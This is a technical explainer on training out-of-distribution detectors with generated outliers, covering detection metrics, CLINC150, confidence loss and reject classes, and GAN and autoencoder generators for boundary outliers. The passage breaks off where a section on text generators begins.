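# Generating artificial outliers to train out-of-distribution detectors, for images and for text

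## Outlier detection and training on generated outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from outside the distribution of a model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of K classes, such as ten kinds of object in a photograph or 150 kinds of request to a voice assistant. An input that belongs to one of these classes is in-distribution, and any other input is an outlier, which the model should decline to classify. In dialogue systems, the classes are the user's possible intents, and researchers call outliers out-of-domain or out-of-scope queries.

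A classifier can learn to reject outliers if its training data includes some. Suitable real outliers are scarce, so researchers have built programs that generate artificial ones.

### Why a classifier answers anyway

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax. The network computes a raw number z_k, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

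A classifier's softmax probabilities over K classes sum to one, so the highest is always at least 1/K. It could in principle give every class a probability of 1/K on an unfamiliar input, but it rarely does. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, on in-distribution examples only. This rewards confident answers on familiar inputs but does not directly constrain the outputs on other inputs. The exponential in the softmax then turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned the top digit a probability of 91% on average.

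*Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a user who asks a phone's assistant to turn on the Bluetooth when the phone has no Bluetooth module. The request matches no supported intent, but it shares the pattern "turn on … please" with many requests that do.

Suppose the assistant has four intents: switch on the Wi-Fi, switch on the torch, set an alarm, and play music. Using invented logits, "turn on the torch please" scores 1, 6, 0 and 0, so the torch intent has a probability of exp(6) / (exp(1) + exp(6) + 1 + 1) = 98.8%. The Bluetooth request scores 4, 3, 0 and 0, so the Wi-Fi intent has a probability of 71.2%.

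A detection score is a number computed for each input and compared with a threshold. The simplest score is the highest class probability. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant accepts the torch request and rejects the Bluetooth one. But if the Wi-Fi logit for the Bluetooth request were 6 instead of 4, the Wi-Fi probability would be 94.8%, and the phone would switch on the Wi-Fi. The method needs outliers to score lower than familiar inputs, but the probabilities themselves can be inaccurate. This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel could still separate noise from digits fairly well, even though their classifier gave noise a class probability of 91%.

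### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical example with twenty in-distribution inputs and five outliers, eighteen of the in-distribution inputs score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.40. The outliers score 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. Twenty in-distribution inputs and five outliers make 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring inputs score higher than all five outliers, which accounts for 90 pairs. The input at 0.60 scores higher than three outliers, and the input at 0.40 scores higher than one. AUROC is therefore 94%, compared with 50% for chance.

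FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs requires a threshold of 0.60, and two of the five outliers pass it, so FPR95 is 40%. Zheng and colleagues consider this the more practical figure because a deployed system runs at one threshold.

FPR95 depends on which class a paper counts as positive. The definition above counts in-distribution inputs as positive, as do Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*. Other papers count outliers as positive, including Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for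 image detectors. FPR95 is then the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching all five outliers takes a threshold just above 0.85. Two of the twenty in-distribution inputs score below it, so FPR95 is 10% instead of 40%. AUROC is 94% under both conventions, because swapping the classes and the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

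A third metric, AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), does change when the positive class is swapped, because a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set. It isn't always obvious which class a paper treated as positive. Zheng and colleagues describe outliers as the positive class for AUPR. But on a test set of 4,500 in-distribution queries and 1,000 outliers, they report an AUPR of 82.79% for a detector whose AUROC, 52.22%, is close to guessing. In-distribution queries make up 81.8% of that set and outliers 18.2%, so the reported AUPR fits the opposite convention.

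### Near outliers, far outliers and CLINC150

Some outliers are much easier to detect than others. Near outliers share the domain or wording of the in-distribution data but not its classes, while far outliers come from another domain. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near outliers to it, and digits, textures and scenery as far outliers.

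The distinction between near and far outliers becomes less clear as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so near outliers are harder by definition. They list the iNaturalist and OpenImage-O collections as far. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), which describes a grouping by similarity of meaning, lists both as near. A result on "near outliers" for ImageNet therefore depends on which list the experimenters used.

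In text, the Bluetooth request is a near outlier, and a remark about last night's football is a far one. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, built two datasets focused on near outliers. They found that the pretrained language models of the time, which others had reported to be robust, did poorly on queries from a supported domain with an unsupported intent.

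A common test for text is CLINC150, which some papers call OSQ, for "out-of-scope queries". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Crowd workers wrote short requests for 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and cooking. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries, for totals of 15,000, 3,000 and 4,500. The dataset also includes 1,200 outliers, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some are queries that workers wrote for a supported intent but that turned out not to match any. Workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. A typical outlier, "Create a contact labeled mom", sounds like a request the assistant could handle.

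Recent papers still use CLINC150, but they don't always split it the same way, and scores from different splits shouldn't be ranked together. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the original test set of 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope queries into the test set and treats only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) re-splits the data 6:1:3.

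### Two ways to train on outliers

The confidence loss of Lee and colleagues keeps the K classes and adds a second term to the training objective:

average of −log p(correct class) on real data + β · average of KL(uniform ‖ predicted) on outliers

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average over the classes of log((1/K) / p_k). It is zero when every class gets probability 1/K and grows as the prediction becomes lopsided. The weight β sets how much the outliers count.

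For text, Zheng and colleagues instead minimise the negative of the entropy, Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is largest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely, so this penalty also pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform. The table below compares the two penalties for four classes, using natural logarithms. The last column adds log 4 to the negative entropy so that both penalties have a minimum of zero.

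| Predicted probabilities on an outlier | KL(uniform ‖ predicted) | log 4 − entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 99.97%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 5.52 | 1.38 |

Both columns reach zero only at the uniform prediction, so the two terms have the same optimum. The right-hand column is the same divergence in the other direction, KL(predicted ‖ uniform). The confidence loss grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty can't exceed log 4, about 1.39. The confidence loss therefore corrects a classifier that is almost certain about an outlier much more strongly than the entropy penalty does.

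The other approach is to add a reject class. The classifier gets an extra output, number K+1, and training treats outliers as ordinary examples with that label. At test time, the classifier rejects an input when the extra class scores highest, so it needs no threshold. However, a single class has to represent everything the system does not support. Zheng and colleagues point out that this space is too broad for a limited sample of outliers to capture, and that adding many irrelevant examples unbalances the training data.

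Larson and colleagues tested a reject class on CLINC150 by training BERT, a leading language model in 2019, to assign outliers to a 151st intent. With 100 training outliers, the reject class caught 40.3% of the test outliers, while a plain threshold on the highest probability caught 52.3%. With 250 training outliers, the reject class caught 59.2%. Accuracy on the supported intents stayed near 97% throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues, using far larger outlier sets, found the reject class less competitive than the ordinary K-class output.

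### Outlier exposure and its limits

Both methods need a source of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues took them from large existing datasets and called the method outlier exposure. For CIFAR image classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images from it. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. The penalty was the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It differs from the KL term of the confidence loss only by the constant log K, so the two have the same gradient.

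Detection improved substantially on kinds of outliers absent from training. For example, a house-number classifier got better at rejecting emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 82.1% to 99.3% for a question classifier, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier of film review sentiment.

The results depend heavily on the outlier dataset, however. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection, and Hendrycks and colleagues emphasized the dataset's diversity as well as its size. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had a worse result when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the confidence loss, using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the outliers. The classifier learned only to spot house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected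 99.8% of SVHN test images but only 9.9% of photographs of other objects, fewer than the 13.6% rejected by a classifier trained without outliers.

In text, too, if the outliers differ from the real data in some superficial way, the network can satisfy the penalty by detecting only that difference. Hendrycks and colleagues had to process the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the in-distribution text, and detection improved significantly when they did. Larson and colleagues added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to 250 real outliers when training a separate in-or-out classifier. Compared with a version trained on only the 250 real outliers and a reduced set of supported queries, the share of outliers caught rose for three simpler models but fell from 46.5% to 40.4% for BERT. The two versions also used different amounts of in-distribution data, so the Wikipedia sentences may not fully explain BERT's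 drop. Still, encyclopaedia prose probably teaches an assistant little about requests such as "create a contact labeled mom".

Dialogue systems seem to need near outliers, which are hard to collect because someone has to know all 150 intents well enough to be sure that a query fits none of them. Even when Larson and colleagues prompted workers specifically for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results qualified. User logs contain plenty of real outliers, but they are unlabelled and mixed in with requests that the system supports. Lang and colleagues add that a small collected sample introduces selection bias. Generating near outliers from in-distribution data alone is meant to avoid the work of collecting them. Hendrycks and colleagues were sceptical that generation was necessary. After comparing real and generated outliers on CIFAR images, they concluded that real, diverse data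 are enough.

### Generative adversarial networks

The first generators used for this purpose were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained in alternating steps. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. One step adjusts the discriminator to raise log D(x) on real images x and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones. The next step holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator to lower log(1 − D(G(z))). If the discriminator gives a generated image a 20% chance of being real, that quantity is log 0.8 = −0.22. If the generator raises that chance to 50%, it falls to −0.69.

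The generator learns how to do this from the gradient. Training multiplies each pixel's effect on the discriminator's output by the effect of each generator parameter on that pixel, then sums over pixels to find the direction in which to move each parameter. This relies on being able to make a pixel very slightly brighter and thereby shift the discriminator's output very slightly.

A perfectly trained GAN reproduces the in-distribution data, so its samples are not useful as outliers. Lee and colleagues therefore added the KL term from their confidence loss to the generator's objective, so that a second gradient from the classifier pushes the generated images away from every known class.

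## Generating boundary images with a GAN, and tests of whether it works

Lee and colleagues designed their GAN to produce boundary outliers, which lie just outside the region of the in-distribution data. They expected a classifier that is unsure all along this boundary to be unsure beyond it too, so a limited number of outliers would be enough.

### The argument for boundary outliers

Lee and colleagues begin their argument with a two-dimensional experiment. The inputs are points in a square from −50 to 50 on each axis, and each of the two classes is a small cloud of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They trained a small network twice with the confidence loss, using 100 outliers each time. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network remained overconfident in areas close to the clouds. When they came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the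 clouds, and unsure even in the outer part of the large square, where it had seen no outliers.

The large square has an area of 10,000, so 100 outliers give one per 100 units of area. The small square has an area of 1,600, so the same number gives one per 16 units, which makes the outliers near the data 6.25 times as dense. Lee and colleagues expected the large square to work too with more outliers. By this arithmetic, it would need 625 to match the small square's density.

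That is practical in two dimensions, but not in many. The sides of the squares differ by a factor of 2.5, so in d dimensions the densities differ by a factor of 2.5^d. This is about 16 in three dimensions, 9,500 in ten and 6 × 10^39 in a hundred. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so d is 3,072. The formula exaggerates the difficulty because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, but scattering outliers evenly over all possible images is still clearly hopeless.

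Density explains why outliers near the data are useful in that region, but not why they should also make the classifier unsure far from the data. Lee and colleagues offered that second effect as an intuition.

### The joint objective

The full method trains a classifier, a generator G and a discriminator D together. The objective is the sum of four averages, and each network affects only some of them:

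| Term | Classifier | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log p(correct class), on real images | lowers it | no effect | no effect |
| β · KL(uniform ‖ predicted), on generated images | lowers it | lowers it | no effect |
| log D(x), on real images | no effect | no effect | raises it |
| log(1 − D(G(z))), on generated images | no effect | lowers it | raises it |

The first two rows are the confidence loss, with generated images in place of real outliers. The last two are the ordinary GAN objective. Each round of training makes three updates:

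1. The discriminator's parameters move to raise the last two terms, which makes it better at telling real images from generated ones.
2. The generator's parameters move to lower log(1 − D(G(z))) plus the KL term.
3. The classifier's parameters move to lower the first two terms, on a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones.

This can place generated images at the boundary. Suppose, for example, that there are four classes and β is 1. The generator's loss for one image is then the KL divergence plus log(1 − D).

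| Generated image | Classifier's prediction | KL | D | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of one class | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 50% | 1.39 |
| At the edge of the data | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.05 | 20% | −0.17 |
| Far away, classifier unsure | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
| Far away, classifier confident | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 1% | 2.07 |

The loss is lowest at the edge of the data. The KL term keeps the generator away from typical images, and the discriminator keeps it close to the data. The balance depends on β. If β were 0.1, the typical image would have a loss of −0.49 and the edge image −0.22, so the generator would go back to imitating the data.

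The last row of the table shows a weakness. The classifier and the generator both minimise the same KL term, the classifier by becoming less confident on a given image and the generator by moving to images on which the classifier is already unsure. The classifier most needs outliers in regions far from the data where it is wrongly confident, but the generator's loss is highest there.

The images the generator does produce also have less effect on the classifier as the KL term falls. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K. With four classes, an outlier that the classifier assigns to one class with 97% probability pushes that class's logit down with a gradient of 0.72. At 40% the gradient is 0.15, and at 25% it is zero. Only the GAN term counteracts this, by pulling generated images back towards the data, where the classifier is confident.

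Lee and colleagues justified the KL term by treating the exponential of the divergence as a rough measure of how dense the real data are at a point. This measure works only if the classifier is already unsure wherever data are scarce, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. They hoped that the two networks would improve each other during training.

### Searching for confident mistakes instead

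*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) trains the generator to raise the KL term instead of lowering it, so that it produces images on which the classifier is confident. The classifier is still trained to lower the KL term on those images.

In their objective, the generator also raises log(1 − D(G(z))) instead of lowering it. It no longer competes with the discriminator, because both are now trained to make generated images easy to tell from real ones. In the table of invented numbers, this generator would move toward the last row, the distant image with a confident prediction. Sricharan and Srivastava reversed the divergence to KL(predicted ‖ uniform) for the generator, but kept the original direction for the classifier because it gives stronger gradients.

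They compared the two generators on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 47 classes. The generator of Lee and colleagues produced complete characters much like the real ones, while theirs produced well-defined fragments. With pictures of clothing as the test outliers, their classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on clothing. On CIFAR-10, they reported an AUROC, averaged across three sets of outliers, about 12% higher than the earlier method's. This is a short workshop paper whose detection results are mostly plots, but its change directly addresses the weakness of the shared KL term.

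### Whether the training must converge

Lee and colleagues' procedure may never converge, because the discriminator's update raises the objective while other steps lower it. They stated that convergence is guaranteed because the procedure steadily lowers the objective, which can't be right given the discriminator's update.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a very small example of a GAN that doesn't settle. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs its one parameter, θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and scores an input x as ψ·x. In the simplest version, the generator lowers the product θψ and the discriminator raises it. The solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data.

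With steps of size 1, the generator's update subtracts ψ from θ, and the discriminator's update then adds the new θ to ψ. Starting from (θ, ψ) = (1, 0), successive rounds give (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and then (1, 0) again. The generator outputs the correct value, 0, twice in every cycle, but each time the discriminator's slope is nonzero, so the next update moves the generator away from 0.

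Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters circle the solution forever. They also proved that certain penalties on the discriminator's gradient make training converge if it starts close enough to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that the parameters also circle the solution under a more recent GAN objective when there is no such penalty.

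The example shows that alternating updates aren't guaranteed to converge. It has no classifier, so it doesn't prove that the joint training of Lee and colleagues cycles without converging, but their algorithm doesn't include a gradient penalty. They trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and reported the best test result.

### The reported results

The main experiments used a 13-layer VGGNet, a standard convolutional image classifier. The test outliers included LSUN, which contains scene photographs, and TinyImageNet, which contains photographs of objects in 200 classes. The table gives the percentage of outliers rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The last column is for the confidence loss with real outliers, which were SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN classifier.

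| Classifier | Test outliers | No outliers in training | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 99.9 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier was much better at detecting outlier photographs when trained with generated outliers than with real house numbers, because training with house numbers only helped it detect other house numbers. For the SVHN classifier, real outliers worked slightly better than generated ones, probably because they were photographs of ten kinds of object, which are more varied than house numbers. The photographs differ from each other in many ways, so a classifier of house numbers can't reject them by learning one simple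 feature.

Without outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on LSUN was 40.7%, below the 50% of random guessing. The GAN raised it to 75.1%, but the classifier still accepted about 61% of LSUN images.

Lee and colleagues also tried samples from an ordinary GAN. Training the classifier to be unsure on these images often improved detection and didn't hurt accuracy. They suggested that an imperfect GAN happens to produce some boundary images too. The joint method did better in every comparison, so the extra KL term seems to help, but an ordinary GAN provides part of the benefit without it.

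In another variant, they added a penalty for generated images that resemble each other. This raised the share of LSUN images that the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected from 39.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the share of SVHN images it rejected from 25.4% to 13.2%, which is no better than a classifier trained without outliers. They described the gains as marginal and left the penalty out of the main method.

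The biggest problem with these numbers is how Lee and colleagues chose their settings. They set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and used them to select β, the batch size and the learning rate from 126 combinations. The classifier never trained on those images, but its settings for detecting LSUN were chosen using LSUN images. Someone who had 1,000 examples of the outliers they expected could train on them directly.

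Hendrycks and colleagues reran the published code without this advantage, using its default settings and testing a single model on all the outliers. They also used a different network and different test sets. For CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95, here the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged, also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. For CIFAR-100, AUROC went from 67.2% to 69.3% and FPR95 from 66.6% to 66.2%. These results suggest that most of the original improvement depended on the tuning or on the weak baseline. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained networks on 80 Million Tiny Images then raised AUROC to 97.2% for CIFAR-10 and 77.9% for CIFAR-100.

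### How much of the boundary the generator covers

Lee and colleagues demonstrated their generator on a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane. An ordinary GAN produced points in the middle of the two clouds, and theirs produced points around the edges. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pointed out a flaw in this demonstration. The classifier that guided the generator had already trained with the confidence loss on outliers from a square around the clouds, from −10 to 10 on each axis. It therefore already had low confidence all around the data, and the generator only had to find those low-confidence regions. Anyone who had such outliers in advance would not need to generate them.

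Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier trained from scratch, jointly with the GAN. After much tuning, the generator did produce points close to the data, but they varied little and followed only part of the boundary. These outliers did not make the classifier a good detector. Vernekar and colleagues attribute the partial coverage to the objective, which rewards points that are near the data and ambiguous to the classifier but does not require them to surround the data.

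The two clouds in their example have unit variance and are centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). For the best possible classifier of these two classes, the log of the ratio between the class probabilities is 20 times the horizontal coordinate. The classifier gives each class a probability of 50% on the line halfway between the clouds, but it gives one class 90% only 0.11 units to either side. At (13, 0), on the outer edge of the right-hand cloud, the log ratio is 260 and the KL divergence from uniform is about 129.

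The KL term is therefore low in a narrow strip between the clouds and very large on their outer sides. It would fall on the outer sides if the classifier became less confident there, but the classifier can only learn that from outliers in those regions, and the KL term steers the generator away from those regions. Real networks produce less extreme logits than this ideal classifier, but the same circularity would arise with any classifier that hasn't been trained on outliers. It would explain why prior training made the original demonstration work.

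Ordinary GANs also have trouble with the edges of a distribution. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) trained one on a single Gaussian cloud that spread equally in every direction, but the generated cloud spread less in some directions than in others. Training a GAN to generate an even layer of points around several clouds looks harder.

Vernekar and colleagues offer only plots of toy data as evidence, and they did not measure how much of the boundary the GAN covered. But if the generator can't surround two clouds of points in a plane, there is little reason to expect it to surround CIFAR-10.

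### Confidence far from the data

The boundary argument also relies on the assumption that a classifier with low confidence at the boundary will have low confidence further out. There is a mathematical reason to doubt this for most networks of this kind.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line outwards from the origin can't leave one and return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a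 constant rate. Unless the two fastest-growing logits rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the fastest-growing class approaches 100%.

Suppose that a classifier has two classes, and that at distance t along such a line the logits are 1 + 0.2t for class A and 3 + 0.1t for class B. Close to the data, at t = 0, class B gets 88%. At t = 20, which we can take as the boundary, both logits are 5 and each class gets 50%, so the confidence loss is already at its minimum. Beyond the boundary, the logits separate again because they grow at different rates. At t = 50 they are 11 and 8, and class A gets 95.3%. At t = 100, it gets 99.97%.

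Vernekar and colleagues found this in practice when they trained a classifier with the confidence loss on outliers close to their two clouds and tested it on the whole square from −50 to 50. It gave confident predictions on many distant outliers. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs can't grow indefinitely, had the same problem less severely. The problem disappeared when the training outliers came from the whole square.

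This conflicts with the original experiment, where outliers from −20 to 20 were enough for the whole square. Both experiments used networks of the same size, but Lee and colleagues filled a square that extended well beyond the clouds, while Vernekar and colleagues placed their outliers close to the clouds. How far uncertainty spreads may depend on such details, which is a problem for a method that relies on that spread.

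Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1 and an image therefore can't move away from the data forever. They tested this case by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which takes most pixels far out of range. They then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images, and the classifier for handwritten digits was that confident on 98.7%. Confident regions therefore exist among valid images, but the clipped images are mostly saturated noise that a camera would never produce.

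Hein and colleagues also tried to remove these regions with much simpler generated outliers. They started from random noise and from training images with shuffled pixels, and smoothed both. They then searched for changes to each image, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that made the classifier most confident, and trained the classifier to be unsure on the changed images. Like Sricharan and Srivastava's generator, this method looks for images on which the classifier is wrongly confident, but it needs no second network.

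Removing confidence far from the data worked very well on noise. For CIFAR-10, the share of cut-back noise images with confident predictions fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. AUROC against SVHN also rose, from 85.0% to 98.1%. But AUROC fell slightly against photographs of classrooms, from 87.2% to 85.8%, and against CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in other classes, from 85.6% to 85.2%. The method did not help detect outliers that resemble the data. For photographs, the ReLU argument probably describes a real defect but not the main difficulty.

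### Confidence loss or reject class

Vernekar and colleagues recommended using a reject class with boundary outliers. In the example with two logits, the reject class would add a third, equal to −3 + 0.6t. At t = 0, the reject class gets 0.2% of the probability, so the classifier doesn't reject familiar inputs. At t = 20, its logit is 9 against 5 and 5, and it gets 96.5%. At t = 100, its logit is 57 against 21 and 13, so the network is still extremely confident far from the data, but now correctly classifies the input as an outlier.

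Training with the confidence loss pushes the logits to be equal at the boundary, but they can easily become unequal further out. Training with a reject class pushes one logit to overtake the others as the input moves away from the data, and it stays largest if the logits keep changing linearly. In the experiment with two clouds and nearby outliers, the reject class detected the distant outliers that the confidence loss missed. With outliers from the whole square, both methods worked. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the reject logit isn't guaranteed to stay largest, because it has to grow fastest in every direction and training encourages this only where there are outliers.

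Two earlier comparisons on images had favoured the confidence loss over a reject class. Hendrycks and colleagues made one of them, using large, varied outlier sets. In the other, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN as the outliers. The classifier with a reject class caught 99.6% of SVHN images but 0.0% of LSUN images. The classifier trained with the confidence loss also did badly on LSUN, catching 10.5%.

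The reject class did badly in a comparison that used real house numbers as outliers. Vernekar and colleagues, who described these outliers as generated, suggested that the reject class did badly because the outliers didn't follow the boundary. That explanation still holds, because house numbers don't surround CIFAR-10. A reject class trained only on house numbers represents house numbers rather than outliers in general, so photographs of rooms don't fit in it.

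*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the choice between the confidence loss and a reject class is less important. It compared several ways of training on outliers, including these two. In theory the methods estimate different scores, but they performed similarly when trained in exactly the same way. So the reject class has a plausible advantage when all the outliers lie close to the data, and little or none when they are varied. In both cases, the result depends mainly on which outliers the classifier is trained on.

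### Boundary outliers from an autoencoder

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, the same group (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder to build a generator whose design was meant to ensure that it covered the boundary. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector called a latent code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. A variational autoencoder learns a distribution of codes, so that new codes can produce new images, and a conditional one also receives the class label.

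Vernekar and colleagues' method assumes that real images lie near a manifold, a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but a few numbers (they used eight) can describe most of the ways digits vary, such as slant and thickness. An image can be an outlier if it lies off the manifold, or if it lies on it but outside the area that the real data fill.

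To leave the surface, they calculate how each pixel changes when each of the eight numbers in the latent code changes slightly. This gives eight directions along the surface. The remaining 776 directions are perpendicular to it. The method picks a random perpendicular direction v of length 1 and adds a multiple of it to a real image x:

outlier = x + βv, with β random between 0.1 and 1

(This β is a distance, unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss.) A change of length 1 spread over 784 pixels alters a typical pixel by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is a digit with faint noise, mostly in the background.

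To make outliers on the surface, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the latent codes of each class and find the ellipsoid around its centre that contains 95% of the training images. They then decode random codes on that ellipsoid, which gives distorted digits. The other 5% of real images lie even further out, so some of these "outliers" must be quite legible. Even so, the classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on digits and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing.

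They trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of outliers. The table compares its FPR95, here the percentage of outliers accepted, with those of their own run of the GAN method and an ordinary classifier. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and NotMNIST contains letters in printed fonts.

| Classifier | Test outliers | Autoencoder and reject class | GAN and confidence loss | No outliers in training |
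|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 1.6 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.0 | 26.5 | 13.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten letters | 6.4 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes | The other five classes | 19.7 | 55.8 | 73.5 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 18.2 |

The autoencoder did far better than the GAN in most of these tests. The GAN method was often no better than an ordinary classifier, as in the rerun by Hendrycks and colleagues. The last row is an important exception, because digits 5 to 9 are near outliers to digits 0 to 4, and the ordinary classifier beat both methods of generating outliers. On clothing, though, the autoencoder did help with near outliers, cutting FPR95 from 73.5% to 19.7%.

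Vernekar and colleagues chose their settings partly by AUROC on NotMNIST for the digit classifiers and on EMNIST for the clothing classifiers, and both sets are also among the test outliers. This biases the results less than tuning for every test set separately would, but it inflates the scores in two of the rows where the autoencoder did best. They also changed the generator and the training method at the same time, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from better coverage of the boundary and how much from the reject class.

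All the images were small and greyscale. Vernekar and colleagues noted that covering all 776 perpendicular directions around each training image would take a great deal of computation, though a few samples were enough for digits and clothing. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has about four times as many pixel values, and the autoencoder would have to encode much more varied content. Vernekar and colleagues left such images to future work, and later generators for them use diffusion models instead.

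## Why gradients do not pass through words

The joint objective of Lee and colleagues trains the generator with gradients from both the discriminator and the classifier. These gradients can reach the generator through the pixels of an image, but not through the choice of each word in a sentence.

### From pixels to words

A text generator usually writes one word at a time. At each position it computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, and picks a word. The discriminator and the classifier then look up the word's embedding, a list of perhaps 100 numbers that represents the word, and take it as input.

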